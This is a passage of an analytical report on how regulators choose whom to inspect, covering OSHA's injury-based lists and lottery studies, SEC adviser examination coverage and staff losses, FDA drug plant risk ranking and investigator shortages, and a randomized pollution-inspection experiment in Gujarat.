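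The figure fairly reflects OSHA's capacity, which would be too small to visit every workplace even if Congress multiplied its staff by ten. But it is a misleading guide to a particular employer's risk of inspection, because OSHA does not spread its inspections evenly.

Suppose 80 percent of federal inspections go to the most hazardous 5 percent of workplaces. Those 290,000 or so workplaces would receive 24,000 inspections a year, or one each every 12 years on average. The other 5.5 million would share 6,000 inspections, or one each every 900 years. The overall average would still be 191 years, but it wouldn't be typical of either group. Over ten years, a hazardous workplace would have a 58 percent chance of at least one inspection, and an ordinary one about a 1 percent chance.

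OSHA's rules clearly steer inspections toward dangerous workplaces, although the 80 percent should not be taken as an estimate. The deaths, severe injuries and complaints that prompt inspections are more common in dangerous work, and emphasis programs target dangerous industries. Repeat visits concentrate inspections further. If inspectors visit one foundry three times, the calculation counts three workplaces.

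Even the number of workplaces is uncertain. In industries without permanent worksites, such as landscaping, OSHA's target lists normally show only the employer's central office, although the dangerous work happens elsewhere. One listed workplace may represent dozens of sites over a year.

Deterrence depends on how likely inspection is for employers who would save money by breaking a rule. The probability is higher than one in 191 if those employers are mostly in dangerous industries. It is lower for an employer whose violations cause slow harm, such as hearing loss or lung disease, because no single event prompts a report to OSHA.

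### How the SEC selects investment advisers

SEC examination staff rank advisers by risk and do not work from public lists with cut-offs. The SEC's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) describes a "risk-based program" aimed at the firms, products and practices that could do the most harm to investors and markets. The SEC's examination handbook gives some of the factors staff consider when ranking advisers. Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026) lists a firm's examination history, tips, time since registration and news reports.

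Until recently the SEC explained even less. In 2023 it described its selection process in a notice to advisers, and InvestmentNews' *SEC provides road map for investment advisory firm examinations* (2023) quotes a compliance expert who could not recall the agency ever having been so explicit.

The annual priorities mostly cover what examiners will look at once they arrive, but they also name some kinds of adviser that will attract attention. The fiscal year 2026 list from the SEC Division of Examinations includes advisers that are also broker-dealers, which may earn more by recommending one product over another. It also includes advisers that have recently merged and those new to managing private funds. The division is interested in products that are complex, costly or hard to sell, especially when advisers recommend them to older people or those saving for retirement.

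Size matters too, and Boujoukos, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers*, expect that large advisers "will always rank high" because of the money they manage and the number of ordinary investors they deal with. This is an informed forecast by lawyers at Morgan Lewis, a firm that advises investment advisers, and not an SEC rule. It follows from targeting by likely harm, since a small error in a large adviser's fees can cost investors more than outright theft by a small adviser.

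The SEC also gives priority to newly registered and never-examined advisers, but examining each new firm once would take up more than a quarter of the adviser examinations it plans for fiscal year 2027. The number of registered advisers grew from about 12,000 in 2017 to more than 16,300 in 2026, or by nearly 500 a year, and the number of new firms was higher still because others closed. Jessica Magee, a lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026), said the tighter budget could mean a longer wait for newly registered firms.

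An adviser who reads all of this still cannot calculate its own chance of an examination. By the reasoning of the inspection games, that uncertainty helps the SEC, but it also means outsiders cannot easily check the agency's choices. If OSHA's software did not draw a factory in a random batch, the factory's owner can object to a visit under that program. An adviser who suspects that SEC officials chose it for a bad reason can only compare its own case with a broad list of factors.

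### A falling share of advisers

The SEC examined 11 percent of advisers in fiscal year 2016, according to InvestmentNews' *Despite leaner budgets, SEC's Clayton anticipates a 5% increase in adviser exams* (2017). The agency then moved about 100 staff to adviser examinations, and coverage rose even though its funding barely changed. Coverage stayed between 14 and 16 percent from fiscal year 2019 to 2024.

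Coverage has since fallen. The table combines figures from the SEC's 2026 budget document with figures Bureaucracy Times took from the agency's fiscal year 2027 budget justification. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents in the examinations division, which also examines broker-dealers, exchanges and other firms.

| Fiscal year | Share of advisers examined | Examinations staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14% | 1,135 |
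| 2025 | 13% | 1,066 |
| 2026 | 9% (estimate) | 942 (enacted) |
| 2027 | 11% (estimate) | 952 (requested) |

Eleven percent of 16,300 advisers is about 1,800 firms. The SEC examined 2,362 in fiscal year 2023, according to Private Funds CFO's *SEC*. The agency's estimates have been unreliable in both directions. A year earlier, it had forecast 12 percent for 2025, which proved too low, and 11 percent for 2026, which it later cut to 9 percent.

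The SEC's coverage, the share of advisers it examines, does not change in proportion to staff. Between 2025 and 2026, the division's staff was projected to fall by 12 percent and its coverage by almost a third. In 2027, the division expects to reverse half of the drop in coverage with ten more people. Bureaucracy Times notes that the SEC explains neither the drop nor the rebound.

Other commitments may account for part of the drop. The SEC aims to examine every systemically important market utility, an institution that much of the financial system depends on to complete trades, each year. If it protects those examinations from cuts, examinations of advisers fall by more. A government shutdown early in fiscal year 2026 also reduced the time available.

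The SEC might restore its coverage quickly by making examinations shorter. Its coverage figure counts every type of examination, including limited ones and those prompted by a tip. Boujoukos and colleagues expect more examinations by correspondence, which count the same as full on-site examinations. The SEC could then report a higher p in the compliance condition while d fell, so the 11 percent coverage planned for 2027 may deter less than the 11 percent of 2016.

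The same caution applies to older figures. Even a full examination can miss a great deal. SEC examiners visited Bernard Madoff's firm and did not find his Ponzi scheme, the largest known.

The coverage rate for broker-dealers is much higher, at 53 percent in fiscal year 2025 and an estimated 45 percent in each of the next two years, but it includes examinations by the industry's own regulators. In fiscal year 2023, when coverage was 49 percent, the SEC's own examiners visited 344 broker-dealers, according to Private Funds CFO. This was about one in ten, a smaller share than for advisers.

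### The departures of 2025

The SEC lost staff quickly because the government offered incentives to leave and the agency could rarely replace those who did. According to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), 871 employees left in fiscal year 2025, or 18 percent of the SEC's staff. The agency had already frozen hiring at the start of fiscal year 2024.

The SEC's inspector general reported that 13 percent of staff took the incentives and left in early 2025, and that some smaller offices lost up to 26 percent (quoted in Boujoukos and colleagues). The overall departure rate was more than five times the previous year's, and the number of contractors fell by about 27 percent.

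The examinations division lost 14 percent, less than most other divisions. The division that writes rules for advisers and funds lost 24 percent, and examiners rely on its specialists to interpret the law.

Headcounts don't measure the expertise an agency loses when staff leave. GAO interviewed 61 SEC employees in May and June 2025, and 33 of them said that departing colleagues had unique knowledge or specialized expertise. GAO did not choose the 61 to represent the whole agency, so the proportion is only suggestive. If it holds across the agency, the SEC's detection probability fell along with its coverage, and no published figure would show the fall in detection probability.

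### What remains for planned inspections

When staff numbers fall, planned inspections can fall by a larger percentage than total inspections. At OSHA, 54 percent of federal inspections in fiscal year 2025 were unprogrammed, meaning they were prompted by events such as accidents, complaints and referrals. If the agency lost another 10 percent of its capacity and still did as many unprogrammed inspections, programmed inspections would have to fall from about 14,000 to 10,900, or by 22 percent.

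OSHA could soften this by handling more complaints by telephone or letter, so the calculation is accurate only if managers make no cuts to reactive work. The directive allows this. A field office is supposed to inspect every workplace on its site-specific list, but a regional administrator can approve a smaller number when resources are short.

The same calculation is impossible for advisers because the SEC's coverage figure does not separate planned examinations from those that follow a tip. A 10 percent loss of capacity would reduce planned examinations by 12.5 percent if they made up four fifths of the total, and by 20 percent if they made up half.

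A shift from planned to reactive inspection would probably reduce the SEC's ability to find violations more than OSHA's. A worker can often see that a machine has no guard and report it before anyone gets hurt, but a client whose adviser charges slightly too much each quarter may never notice. According to Bureaucracy Times, the SEC told advisers in June 2026 that its examinations had often led firms to refund clients after billing errors. Few of those clients could have sent the agency a tip.

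### Firms that inspectors rarely or never see

Federal OSHA will never inspect most of the employers it covers. The site-specific program excludes workplaces with fewer than 20 employees, so a small shop outside the emphasis industries is unlikely to be inspected unless someone dies, suffers a severe injury or complains. Workers who fear dismissal or deportation may not complain, which helps their employers avoid inspection.

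An investment adviser is much more likely to be examined eventually. If the SEC chose 11 percent of advisers at random every year, 31 percent would go ten years without an examination. Because the SEC favors large, new and never-examined firms, the advisers that wait longest are probably small and medium-sized ones that it examined once, years ago, and has received no tips about, and their records are clean mainly because no one has examined them recently.

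### Injury rates before and after a visit

If OSHA inspects a group of workplaces because their injury rates were high in 2023, and their rates are much lower in 2026, some of the fall would have happened without the inspections. If 1,000 workplaces each had 100 full-time employees and the same underlying risk, averaging three DART cases a year, more than 30 of them would report seven or more cases in a given year by chance alone. If OSHA inspected those workplaces, they would average about three cases the following year even if the inspections had no effect.

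Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones in the same industry is misleading, because OSHA chose the inspected ones for being worse. Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA used a lottery to choose among workplaces with high injury rates, which removed that difference within that group.

The SEC's counts of billing errors do not reliably measure advisers' conduct either, because they also fall when examiners visit fewer advisers, choose different ones or look less closely. Economists have therefore studied how advisers behave when the SEC office that oversees them is short of staff for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

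## Agency records: how the FDA chooses drug plants, and its shortage of experienced investigators

Congress once required the FDA to inspect every domestic drug plant at least once every two years. By 2004 the number of plants had been growing for 25 years while inspections had fallen, and the agency conceded in its *Risk-Based Method for Prioritizing CGMP Inspections of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Sites* that it no longer had the resources to comply. The FDA began ranking plants by risk in fiscal year 2005. In 2012 Congress replaced the two-year rule with a "risk-based schedule", which also covers foreign plants.

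### How the FDA ranks plants

The ranking applies only to *surveillance inspections*, the FDA's routine inspections of plants whose drugs are already on sale. The agency decides separately when to inspect a plant before approving a drug or because it suspects a problem. Its manual, *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2023), describes the ranking procedure (CDER is the FDA's drug center).

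FDA staff start with a catalog of plants that make finished drugs or active ingredients for the US market. They leave out some kinds of plant, such as medical gas plants, which have their own selection process. A model then scores each remaining plant.

| Factor | What the FDA considers |
|---|---|
| Time | Years since the last surveillance inspection, if there was one |
| Compliance history | The record of the plant, and of other plants in its country or region |
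| Foreign inspections | What regulators the FDA trusts have found there |
| Type of plant | Manufacturer, packager or testing laboratory |
| Patient exposure | How many patients the plant's drugs reach |
| Hazard signals | Recalls, and defect reports from companies, doctors and patients |
| Product risk | For example, whether the drug must be sterile, and how close an effective dose is to a harmful one |

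The scoring relies partly on data and partly on experts' judgment. A plant that makes sterile injections, has just recalled a batch and had its last inspection five years ago should rank far above one that only packages tablets and passed an inspection last year.

Staff then adjust the ranking by hand. They remove plants where the last inspection found violations serious enough for regulatory action, because enforcement staff decide when to return to those. They also remove plants on "import alert", whose products the FDA can already stop at the border. Every plant that has never had a surveillance inspection goes on the list, whatever its score. The length of the list depends on how many visits the inspection office can make.

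The FDA's method is more open than the SEC's, but the manual does not give the weight of each factor, so a plant cannot work out its own rank. Outsiders can't check the ranking either. FDA staff review the model every year and test whether the factors correlate with certain outcomes. If those outcomes include inspection findings, the findings come only from plants the agency chose to visit.

The FDA may now use AI to help choose which drug plants to inspect. When it launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff, in June 2025, it said it was already using the tool to identify high-priority inspection targets. The law firm Reed Smith, in *FDA inspections in 2025*, told companies to expect "more precision in enforcement actions as machine learning models evolve". But the manual, which the FDA last revised two months after the launch, does not mention AI. Neither the announcement nor the forecast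 is evidence that AI finds more violations than the scoring model does.

### Plants the FDA has never seen

Visiting unknown plants first makes sense because some makers of over-the-counter drugs can legally sell in the United States before the FDA has inspected them. But the FDA postponed most surveillance inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, so more plants had never had one or had gone five years without one. GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) reports that prioritizing this backlog left fewer visits for the plants that the model ranked as most dangerous. In fiscal year 2024 the FDA planned shorter inspections at some low-risk plants to free up time, and the share of planned visits going to higher-risk plants rose for the first time since the pandemic began.

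### Fewer inspections than before the pandemic

The FDA carried out 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal year 2023, 36 percent fewer than in 2019, according to GAO. The totals include preapproval and for-cause inspections.

| Location | Inspections, FY 2019 | Inspections, FY 2023 | Plants, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 694 | 444 | 1,980 |
| India | 305 | 212 | 592 |
| China | 167 | 90 | 487 |
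| Other foreign countries | 505 | 319 | 1,684 |
| Total | 1,671 | 1,065 | 4,743 |

In 2023 the FDA made about one inspection for every three plants in India and one for every five in China. Across all countries, that year's rate averaged one inspection per plant every four and a half years. This is far more often than OSHA inspects workplaces, but less than half as often as the old two-year rule required.

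More recent figures use a narrower count, of "quality assurance" inspections. *Somewhere in Time* (Claud and Schwartz, 2025) reports more than 1,300 of these in fiscal year 2019. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* lists 972 for 2024 and 1,248 for 2025, which is close to the 2019 level. Inspections in the United States rose by 270 between 2024 and 2025, while foreign inspections rose only from 540 to 546. Some of the domestic increase may reflect a change in what the agency counts, because the 2025 edition is the first to include makers of medical gases, and 1,698 of their 1,704 sites are American.

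### Why investigators leave

FDA officials told GAO that they could not return to the earlier number of inspections because they had too few investigators and too many of those they had were new. Most investigators belong to a general pool of about 230 positions based in the United States, where the vacancy rate rose from 9 percent in November 2021 to 16 percent in June 2024. From October 2021 to June 2024, the agency hired 105 people into the pool and lost the same number.

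Of the investigators who left their posts, 61 percent took other jobs at the FDA, 29 percent left the agency and 10 percent retired. Officials named travel as the biggest cause. Investigators spend between 25 and 75 percent of their time traveling, often alone, and one traveled 41 hours to reach an inspection in China. When an investigator inspects three plants on a three-week trip, the first report may be due before the investigator gets home. Pay also matters, but at least 42 percent of those who moved to other FDA centers did so for the same salary.

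Replacing an experienced investigator takes years. The FDA aims to have new staff inspecting US plants on their own within 18 months, and they typically need two to three years before they can inspect a foreign plant alone. In June 2024, 36 percent of the general pool had not reached that point, which is close to the share expected from turnover. If 22 percent of staff leave every year, as in 2022 and 2023, and new and old staff are equally likely to leave, about 39 percent will have less than two years' experience at any given time. Senior investigators also complete fewer inspections of their own because they have to train the others.

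The shortage affects foreign inspections most, because the specialists who do them come from the same pool of investigators. After the FDA offered more money for foreign trips, its US-based team of foreign inspection specialists grew from 10 of 20 positions filled in 2021 to 18 of 21 in 2024. Vacancy rates were higher in its offices abroad, where four of seven investigator positions in India and seven of nine in China were vacant in June 2024.

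In 2024 the FDA had plans to improve pay and training, but none that fully dealt with travel, workload or family life. Officials said the agency would miss its inspection targets if investigators traveled less. GAO replied that the agency was already missing them because it was losing experienced staff. By December 2025 the FDA had not fully implemented most of GAO's recommendations on staffing and other problems, according to GAO's *FDA* (2026).

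Staffing has not recovered since. The drug inspectorate, which also covers animal drugs, had 210 investigators in October 2025 (Sweeney 2025, *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*). In March 2026 its deputy director, Ivy Sweeney, put the number at "just over 200" and expected to add about 45 in the next year or so (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA official*). The inspectorate hired 35 people a year in the period GAO studied. If turnover is still 22 percent, it will lose about 45 people in a year and must hire about 90 to grow by 45. Even if it hires that many, few recruits will be able to inspect a foreign plant alone before 2028. The FDA as a whole had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after the layoffs and early retirements of 2025 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

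### Advance notice and the plant's own interpreter

Foreign plants must meet the same standards as American ones, but the FDA has generally told them in advance when it will inspect. In its current trials, announced inspections come with at least eight weeks' notice. Notice gives investigators time to arrange visas, transport, interpreters and some assurance of their own safety, and Sweeney adds that foreign trips cost too much to risk wasting one. But eight weeks is also long enough for a plant to clean a filling line or rewrite a batch record, so notice lowers the probability of detecting violations.

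Language barriers also weaken foreign inspections. Investigators have generally relied on the plant to provide translation, so a worker who wants to report a problem may have to do so through someone the employer chose. The FDA designed a trial in China to compare interpreters provided by plants with independent ones. In July 2025 it told GAO that it could not start the trial until it had the resources, according to an update to GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022).

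Inspection results do not show how much these weaknesses matter. *More unannounced inspections at foreign food and medical facilities*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports the FDA's claim that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even with advance notice. That comparison covers food as well as drugs. For drug plants alone, Claud and Schwartz report that the latest inspection found no need for regulatory action at 98 percent of European plants, 93 percent of Chinese, 92 percent of American and 87 percent of Indian ones. The Chinese and American rates may be similar because the plants are equally good, or because investigators who arrive on a known date with a borrowed interpreter may miss more problems.

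### The trial of unannounced visits

The FDA began a trial in March 2022 that could help separate these explanations. The agency plans about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections in India and China, and will compare the violations found, the costs and the practical obstacles. "Unannounced" includes visits with up to 72 hours' notice.

GAO describes logistical results from the first phase in India. Twice, FDA investigators arrived to find another country's regulator already at work, which caused no difficulty. When they found that one plant had gone out of business and another was not ready for an inspection, each time they went to a different plant the next day. The trial showed that surprise visits were feasible, which removes one argument for giving notice. GAO gives no figures on whether surprise visits uncovered more violations than announced ones, and the FDA expected the final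 evaluation to take several years.

The trial has progressed slowly and unevenly. By May 2024 the FDA had started 110 of the unannounced inspections but only 32 of the announced ones. The trial was about 61 percent complete in October 2025 and about 62 percent complete the following March. For safety, the FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced visit, whereas most foreign inspections used to have one. Unless the announced visits in the trial also have two, any extra violations found on unannounced visits could be due to the second investigator rather than the surprise.

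Without waiting for the trial's results, the FDA announced in May 2025 that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. It carried out more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before, according to *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*, a news report from the professional society RAPS. The inspection games give good reasons for this policy, but it will make the trial harder to finish, because the FDA still needs more than 200 announced visits for comparison unless it has sharply increased them since 2024.

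### Relying on other regulators

The FDA can accept a European regulator's inspection report in place of its own surveillance visit. It did so about 100 times in fiscal year 2019 and, according to GMP-Verlag's *FDA*, a record 198 times in 2024. This saves a good deal of work, but mostly in Europe, where plants have the best records. The FDA used European reports on plants outside Europe, including in India and China, about 30 times in 2021 and fewer than five times in 2023, because European inspectors were traveling less.

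A European report on an Indian or Chinese plant may also miss the production that supplies the United States, because these plants are more likely than European ones to make drugs for the two markets on separate lines or in separate buildings. The FDA has no agreement to accept the findings of Indian or Chinese regulators, and its officials doubt that those regulators have the capacity.

The arrangement has made the staffing problem worse. Investigators make fewer trips to Europe, so a larger share of their foreign travel is to India and China. Those trips are longer and harder on the people the agency is trying to keep.

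### Inspecting from a distance

Since 2012 the FDA has had the power to demand a plant's records without visiting. It did so nearly 600 times in fiscal year 2021 as a partial substitute for inspections. Records requests have proved most useful for asking many firms the same narrow question at once. When tests found toxic methanol in hand sanitizer, the agency sent about 700 requests to manufacturers to find out whether they tested for contaminants. Without an inspection, it could block imports from firms that failed to answer or answered inadequately.

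Reviewing records is a poor substitute for a full inspection. Plants sometimes sent the wrong documents, or far too many. A remote review that gathers the same information as an inspection takes about as long and uses the same investigators, so it saves only the travel. All ten current and former investigators GAO interviewed preferred to inspect in person except in limited circumstances.

Video tours are weaker still, because the plant holds the camera and, as of 2024, faced no penalty for refusing to show a particular machine. In a physical inspection, the FDA can act against a plant that will not let an investigator photograph that machine. The FDA held only nine video tours from fiscal year 2021 to 2023.

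The FDA can test drugs without the plant's cooperation. *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026) reports that the agency plans to test more prescription drugs for impurities, after journalists found that it had failed to regularly test even drugs from factories with serious violations. The agency intends to use the results to plan inspections, according to GMP-Verlag's *FDA unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities*. A contaminated sample is a strong reason to visit a plant, but a clean one is weaker evidence that a visit is unnecessary, since a badly run plant can still produce good batches.

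### Inspectors paid for by the industry

The FDA got nearly half of its money in fiscal year 2024 from fees paid by the companies it regulates, a larger share than in 2008, according to GAO. Makers of generic drugs pay fees for applications and for each plant. These fees fund 87 of the 210 drug investigators, or 41 percent.

Generic-drug fees are steadier than an annual appropriation. When Congress let the FDA's funding lapse in October 2025, the agency's list of priorities included surveillance inspections funded by these fees but not routine surveillance without fee funding, according to Miller (2025), who heads its inspection office. Which plants the FDA could still visit therefore depended on the source of funding as well as on risk.

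Critics of fee funding worry that an agency will go easy on companies that pay its staff. The danger is smaller than when a company hires its own auditor, because a generic-drug plant must pay the fee regardless of what the inspection finds and cannot choose a more lenient investigator. The industry has more influence every five years, when the fee law comes up for renewal and the FDA negotiates with companies over what the fees will fund. Companies want fast approvals and have less reason to ask for surprise inspections. Staffing and inspection records show how much the FDA would lose if the fees stopped, but not whether relying on them has made it more lenient.

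## Field experiments: what random inspections and audits change

Five studies examine inspections or audits that were assigned at least partly by lottery. Two cover American workplaces, two cover polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and one covers Danish taxpayers.

### Random inspections in California

California runs its own workplace safety program and must choose some of its inspections at random, according to ISHN's *Workplace safety inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs*. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the state had not inspected. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and injury costs fell by 26 percent. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95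 percent confidence intervals (converted from logarithms) of about 2 to 16 percent for injury rates and about 8 to 40 percent for costs.

Levine and colleagues found no sign of the job losses that critics often blame on safety inspections. They also found no sign that the inspected firms lost sales, had worse credit ratings or were more likely to close, although a study of 818 workplaces could miss a small loss.

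The study's main weakness is its comparison group. The researchers had no record of the workplaces the lottery had not picked, so they matched each inspected firm with another in the same industry and region that had not been inspected in the previous two years. The US Department of Labor notes in its review of the study that inspectors had some discretion to skip workplaces the lottery had picked, so a skipped workplace could have ended up in the comparison group. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which supports the comparison, but the department rated the causal evidence as only "moderate" because firms were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

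### OSHA's lottery

The federal study is much larger, and its comparison group consists of workplaces that actually lost a lottery. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran an earlier version of its current site-specific program. It surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries, nearly all with at least 40 employees, and used their reported injury rates to draw up two lists. The primary list contained the 3,500 or so workplaces with the highest rates, and the secondary list contained the next 7,000.

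For the 2008 lists, OSHA used a 2007 survey of 2006 injuries. A workplace went on the primary list if it had at least 11 DART cases per 100 full-time employees, or at least 9 cases that led to days away from work. Workplaces with 7 to 11 DART cases, or 5 to 9 cases with days away, went on the secondary list. Over the decade studied, the average DART rate was 12.8 on the primary list and 7.0 on the secondary list, compared with 2.3 in the private sector overall.

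OSHA then sent each of its 81 area offices the local part of the primary list. An office that could not inspect every workplace on its list entered the number it could inspect, and software drew that many at random. If the office finished early, the software drew another batch. An office moved on to the secondary list only after it had finished its primary list, and it followed the same procedure there.

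Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the lists from 2001 to 2010. They kept only those that an office had started but not finished, because an office that inspected every workplace on its list left none for comparison. This left 6,977 cases in which the software had assigned a workplace to inspection and 9,164 in which it had not. (A workplace counts more than once if it was on the list in several years.) More than half were in manufacturing, and most of the others were in warehousing, transportation, wholesale trade or nursing care.

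Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. An injury counted as serious if it kept the worker away from work for at least a day.

### From assignment to inspection

OSHA did not inspect every workplace that the software picked. It had inspected 73 percent of them by the end of the following calendar year and 78 percent by four years after the draw. Some inspectors could not find the workplace, and some offices got permission to leave a batch unfinished. OSHA also inspected 28 percent of the unassigned workplaces within the same four years, often because they appeared on a later list.

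Because these exceptions could have biased a comparison of inspected with uninspected workplaces, the researchers compared all the workplaces the software had picked with all those it had not. An inspector might fail to find a workplace because it was shrinking or about to close, for example, and a shrinking workplace has fewer injuries anyway. The researchers found that assignment alone reduced serious injuries by 3 to 4 percent. The 9 percent figure is an estimate of the effect of an actual inspection, after adjusting for the assigned workplaces that OSHA missed and the unassigned ones that it visited.

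That adjustment makes a large difference. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by a foundation that funded the research, reports that in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, each inspection reduced serious injuries by 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries, over four years. The foundation called this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence", because a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. It also acknowledged that the estimate was conservative, since it ignored later inspections of unassigned workplaces. The published estimate accounts for those inspections and covers an additional year. Even so, the basic difference between the assigned and unassigned groups is only about twice its standard error, so the lottery provides good evidence that inspections reduce injuries but only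 a rough estimate of how much.

Either estimate would justify the cost to OSHA, which the foundation puts at about $3,400 per inspection. Johnson and colleagues value a serious injury at about $53,500, including lost wages and medical care, so an inspection that prevents 2.4 injuries would save about $128,000, and one that prevents 0.8 would save about $43,000. Neither figure includes what employers spent to make their workplaces safer.

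### Injuries that employers report themselves

The employers in the federal study supplied the injury figures, and an inspection could change how they report as well as how they work. An employer that OSHA has just fined for poor records may start recording injuries it used to ignore, which would hide some of the inspection's benefit. An employer that wants to avoid another visit may leave injuries out, which would look like an improvement in safety.

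Johnson and colleagues concentrated on injuries with days away from work because these are harder to leave out of the records than a sprain or a cut. They also repeated the analysis without any workplace that OSHA had ever cited for bad records, and the effect became slightly larger, though the citations only identify employers whom OSHA caught. If employers had under-reported injuries to stay off the lists, an unusual number of workplaces should have reported rates just below the cut-offs. The data showed no such excess, but employers could hardly have aimed for a cut-off that OSHA set two years later and usually changed from year to year.

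The California study is more reassuring on this point because it measured injuries by workers' compensation claims instead of reports to the regulator. An employer can pressure workers not to claim, but an injured worker who needs medical care or payment for lost wages has a strong reason to claim anyway. The same three researchers conducted both studies, but they used different workplaces and injury records, and the estimates are very close.

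### Workplaces OSHA did not visit

Johnson and colleagues also used the lottery to test whether the threat of an inspection is enough to improve safety. A workplace just above the cut-off for the primary list was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected over two years than one just below it, although their injury rates were almost the same. The researchers compared workplaces near the cut-offs that OSHA had not picked for inspection. Those just above had no fewer injuries in the following year than those just below. The most precise of the three comparisons makes a reduction of more than about 4 percent unlikely.

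This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems, because OSHA did not tell employers they were on a list until an inspector arrived, so they could not respond to being on it. In Harrington's model, firms know when they are in the watched group. The lottery shows that secretly raising a firm's inspection probability does not change its behavior, but it cannot show how employers would have behaved if OSHA had written to everyone on the primary list.

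News of an inspection might still spread afterwards. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, used the same lottery to study workplaces connected to the inspected ones. Over the following four years, the rate of serious injuries fell by 2.2 percent at other sites of the same company, and by 7.7 percent at those in the same OSHA region (roughly a tenth of the country).

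After OSHA finds a violation at one site, the company has good reason to check its others. If OSHA finds the same violation at a second site within three years, it can classify it as a repeat violation, which carries a much higher maximum penalty. For part of the period, OSHA also gave priority to inspecting the other sites of companies with especially dangerous violations. But the true effect at other sites is probably smaller than the estimated 7.7 percent. That estimate is nearly as large as the effect at the inspected workplace, and it would be surprising if hearing about an inspection from a colleague did almost as much good as having one.

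Johnson and colleagues found no clear effect on other companies, either among workplaces in the same industry and local labor market or among those in the same industry and zip code. Injuries fell slightly in every group, but chance could explain the declines. The inspections therefore had a specific deterrent effect that extended to the rest of the inspected company, but no general deterrent effect that the researchers could detect. This is discouraging for a regulator that visits very few firms, although inspections that other companies don't hear about are a poor test of general deterrence.

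### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

Gujarat has strict pollution limits and some of India's most polluted rivers. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board enforces the limits at about 20,000 plants and can order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the Board on an experiment with 960 plants that began in August 2009. For half of the plants, they doubled the rate of inspection and assigned the extra inspections at random. The Board also continued to inspect plants of its own choosing.

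The extra inspections did little to reduce pollution. At the end of the experiment, about 60 percent of pollution readings at plants without them were within the legal limit. In one analysis in the supplement by Duflo and colleagues, doubling inspections raised this share by only 2.5 percentage points and barely changed average pollution. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The formal models suggest one explanation. Doubling the inspection probability doubles the expected penalty only if penalties follow violations, and in Gujarat they often did not. Estimates in the supplement imply that officials took no action about 70 percent of the time even when a plant's last reading was more than five times the limit. They were even less likely to act on smaller violations. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were in the treatment group and acted on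 similar findings in similar ways, so they did not take findings from the extra inspections less seriously.

When the Board did act, it could be persistent. At one plant, an inspection in September 2008 led to a closure order in January 2009. The plant installed new equipment within about two weeks. Inspectors returned twice and evidently found the equipment inadequate, because the Board ordered the plant to close again in May. It withdrew the order in June, after the plant changed its production process.

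When penalties are this selective, inspections have the most effect at the worst plants, which random inspections seldom reach. Suppose that 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the Board punishes only those. Twenty random inspections would reach two of them on average. If officials knew the plants well enough to send six of the twenty inspections to extreme polluters, the Board would impose three times as many penalties.

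Duflo and colleagues found that the Board concentrated its own inspections on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. They estimated that inspections the Board chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

The researchers estimated the threefold difference using a model of how the Board and the plants behave, fitted to data from the experiment. They did not compare the two kinds of inspection directly through random assignment. The model also implies that officials had poor information about which plants polluted most, so better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

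### Why OSHA's random inspections did more

Random inspections clearly helped in the OSHA experiment and barely helped in the Gujarat one. Much of the difference comes from which sites were in the lottery. OSHA drew at random only from a list of workplaces whose injury rates were three to six times the national average, so it had already done most of its targeting before the draw. In Gujarat, the extra inspections went to ordinary and extreme polluters alike, and many of the plants already complied.

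The consequences of a violation also differed. When an OSHA inspector found a violation, the agency issued a citation a few weeks later and typically imposed a fine. The fines were small, and OSHA often reduced them if the employer fixed the problem immediately. But an employer did not have to be among the worst in the state to be fined, whereas a Gujarati plant slightly over the limit could expect at most a letter.

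Employers may also have learned more from OSHA's inspections than plant managers in Gujarat did from theirs. An employer in the OSHA lottery had gone at least two years without a comprehensive safety inspection, and the inspector explained which hazards needed attention and how to run a better safety program. Some employers may have made changes simply because they learned something. The Gujarat plants already averaged 1.2 inspections a year, so their managers were less likely to learn anything new from another visit.

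Costs probably mattered as well. Many workplace hazards, such as a missing guard or a blocked exit, are cheap to fix, while a plant that exceeds its pollution limit may have to buy and run expensive equipment. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

The OSHA result therefore does not support choosing workplaces at random. A 9 percent reduction prevents far fewer injuries at a workplace that has few to begin with, and Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing better, even among the workplaces on its lists.

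### Auditors whom the plant does not choose

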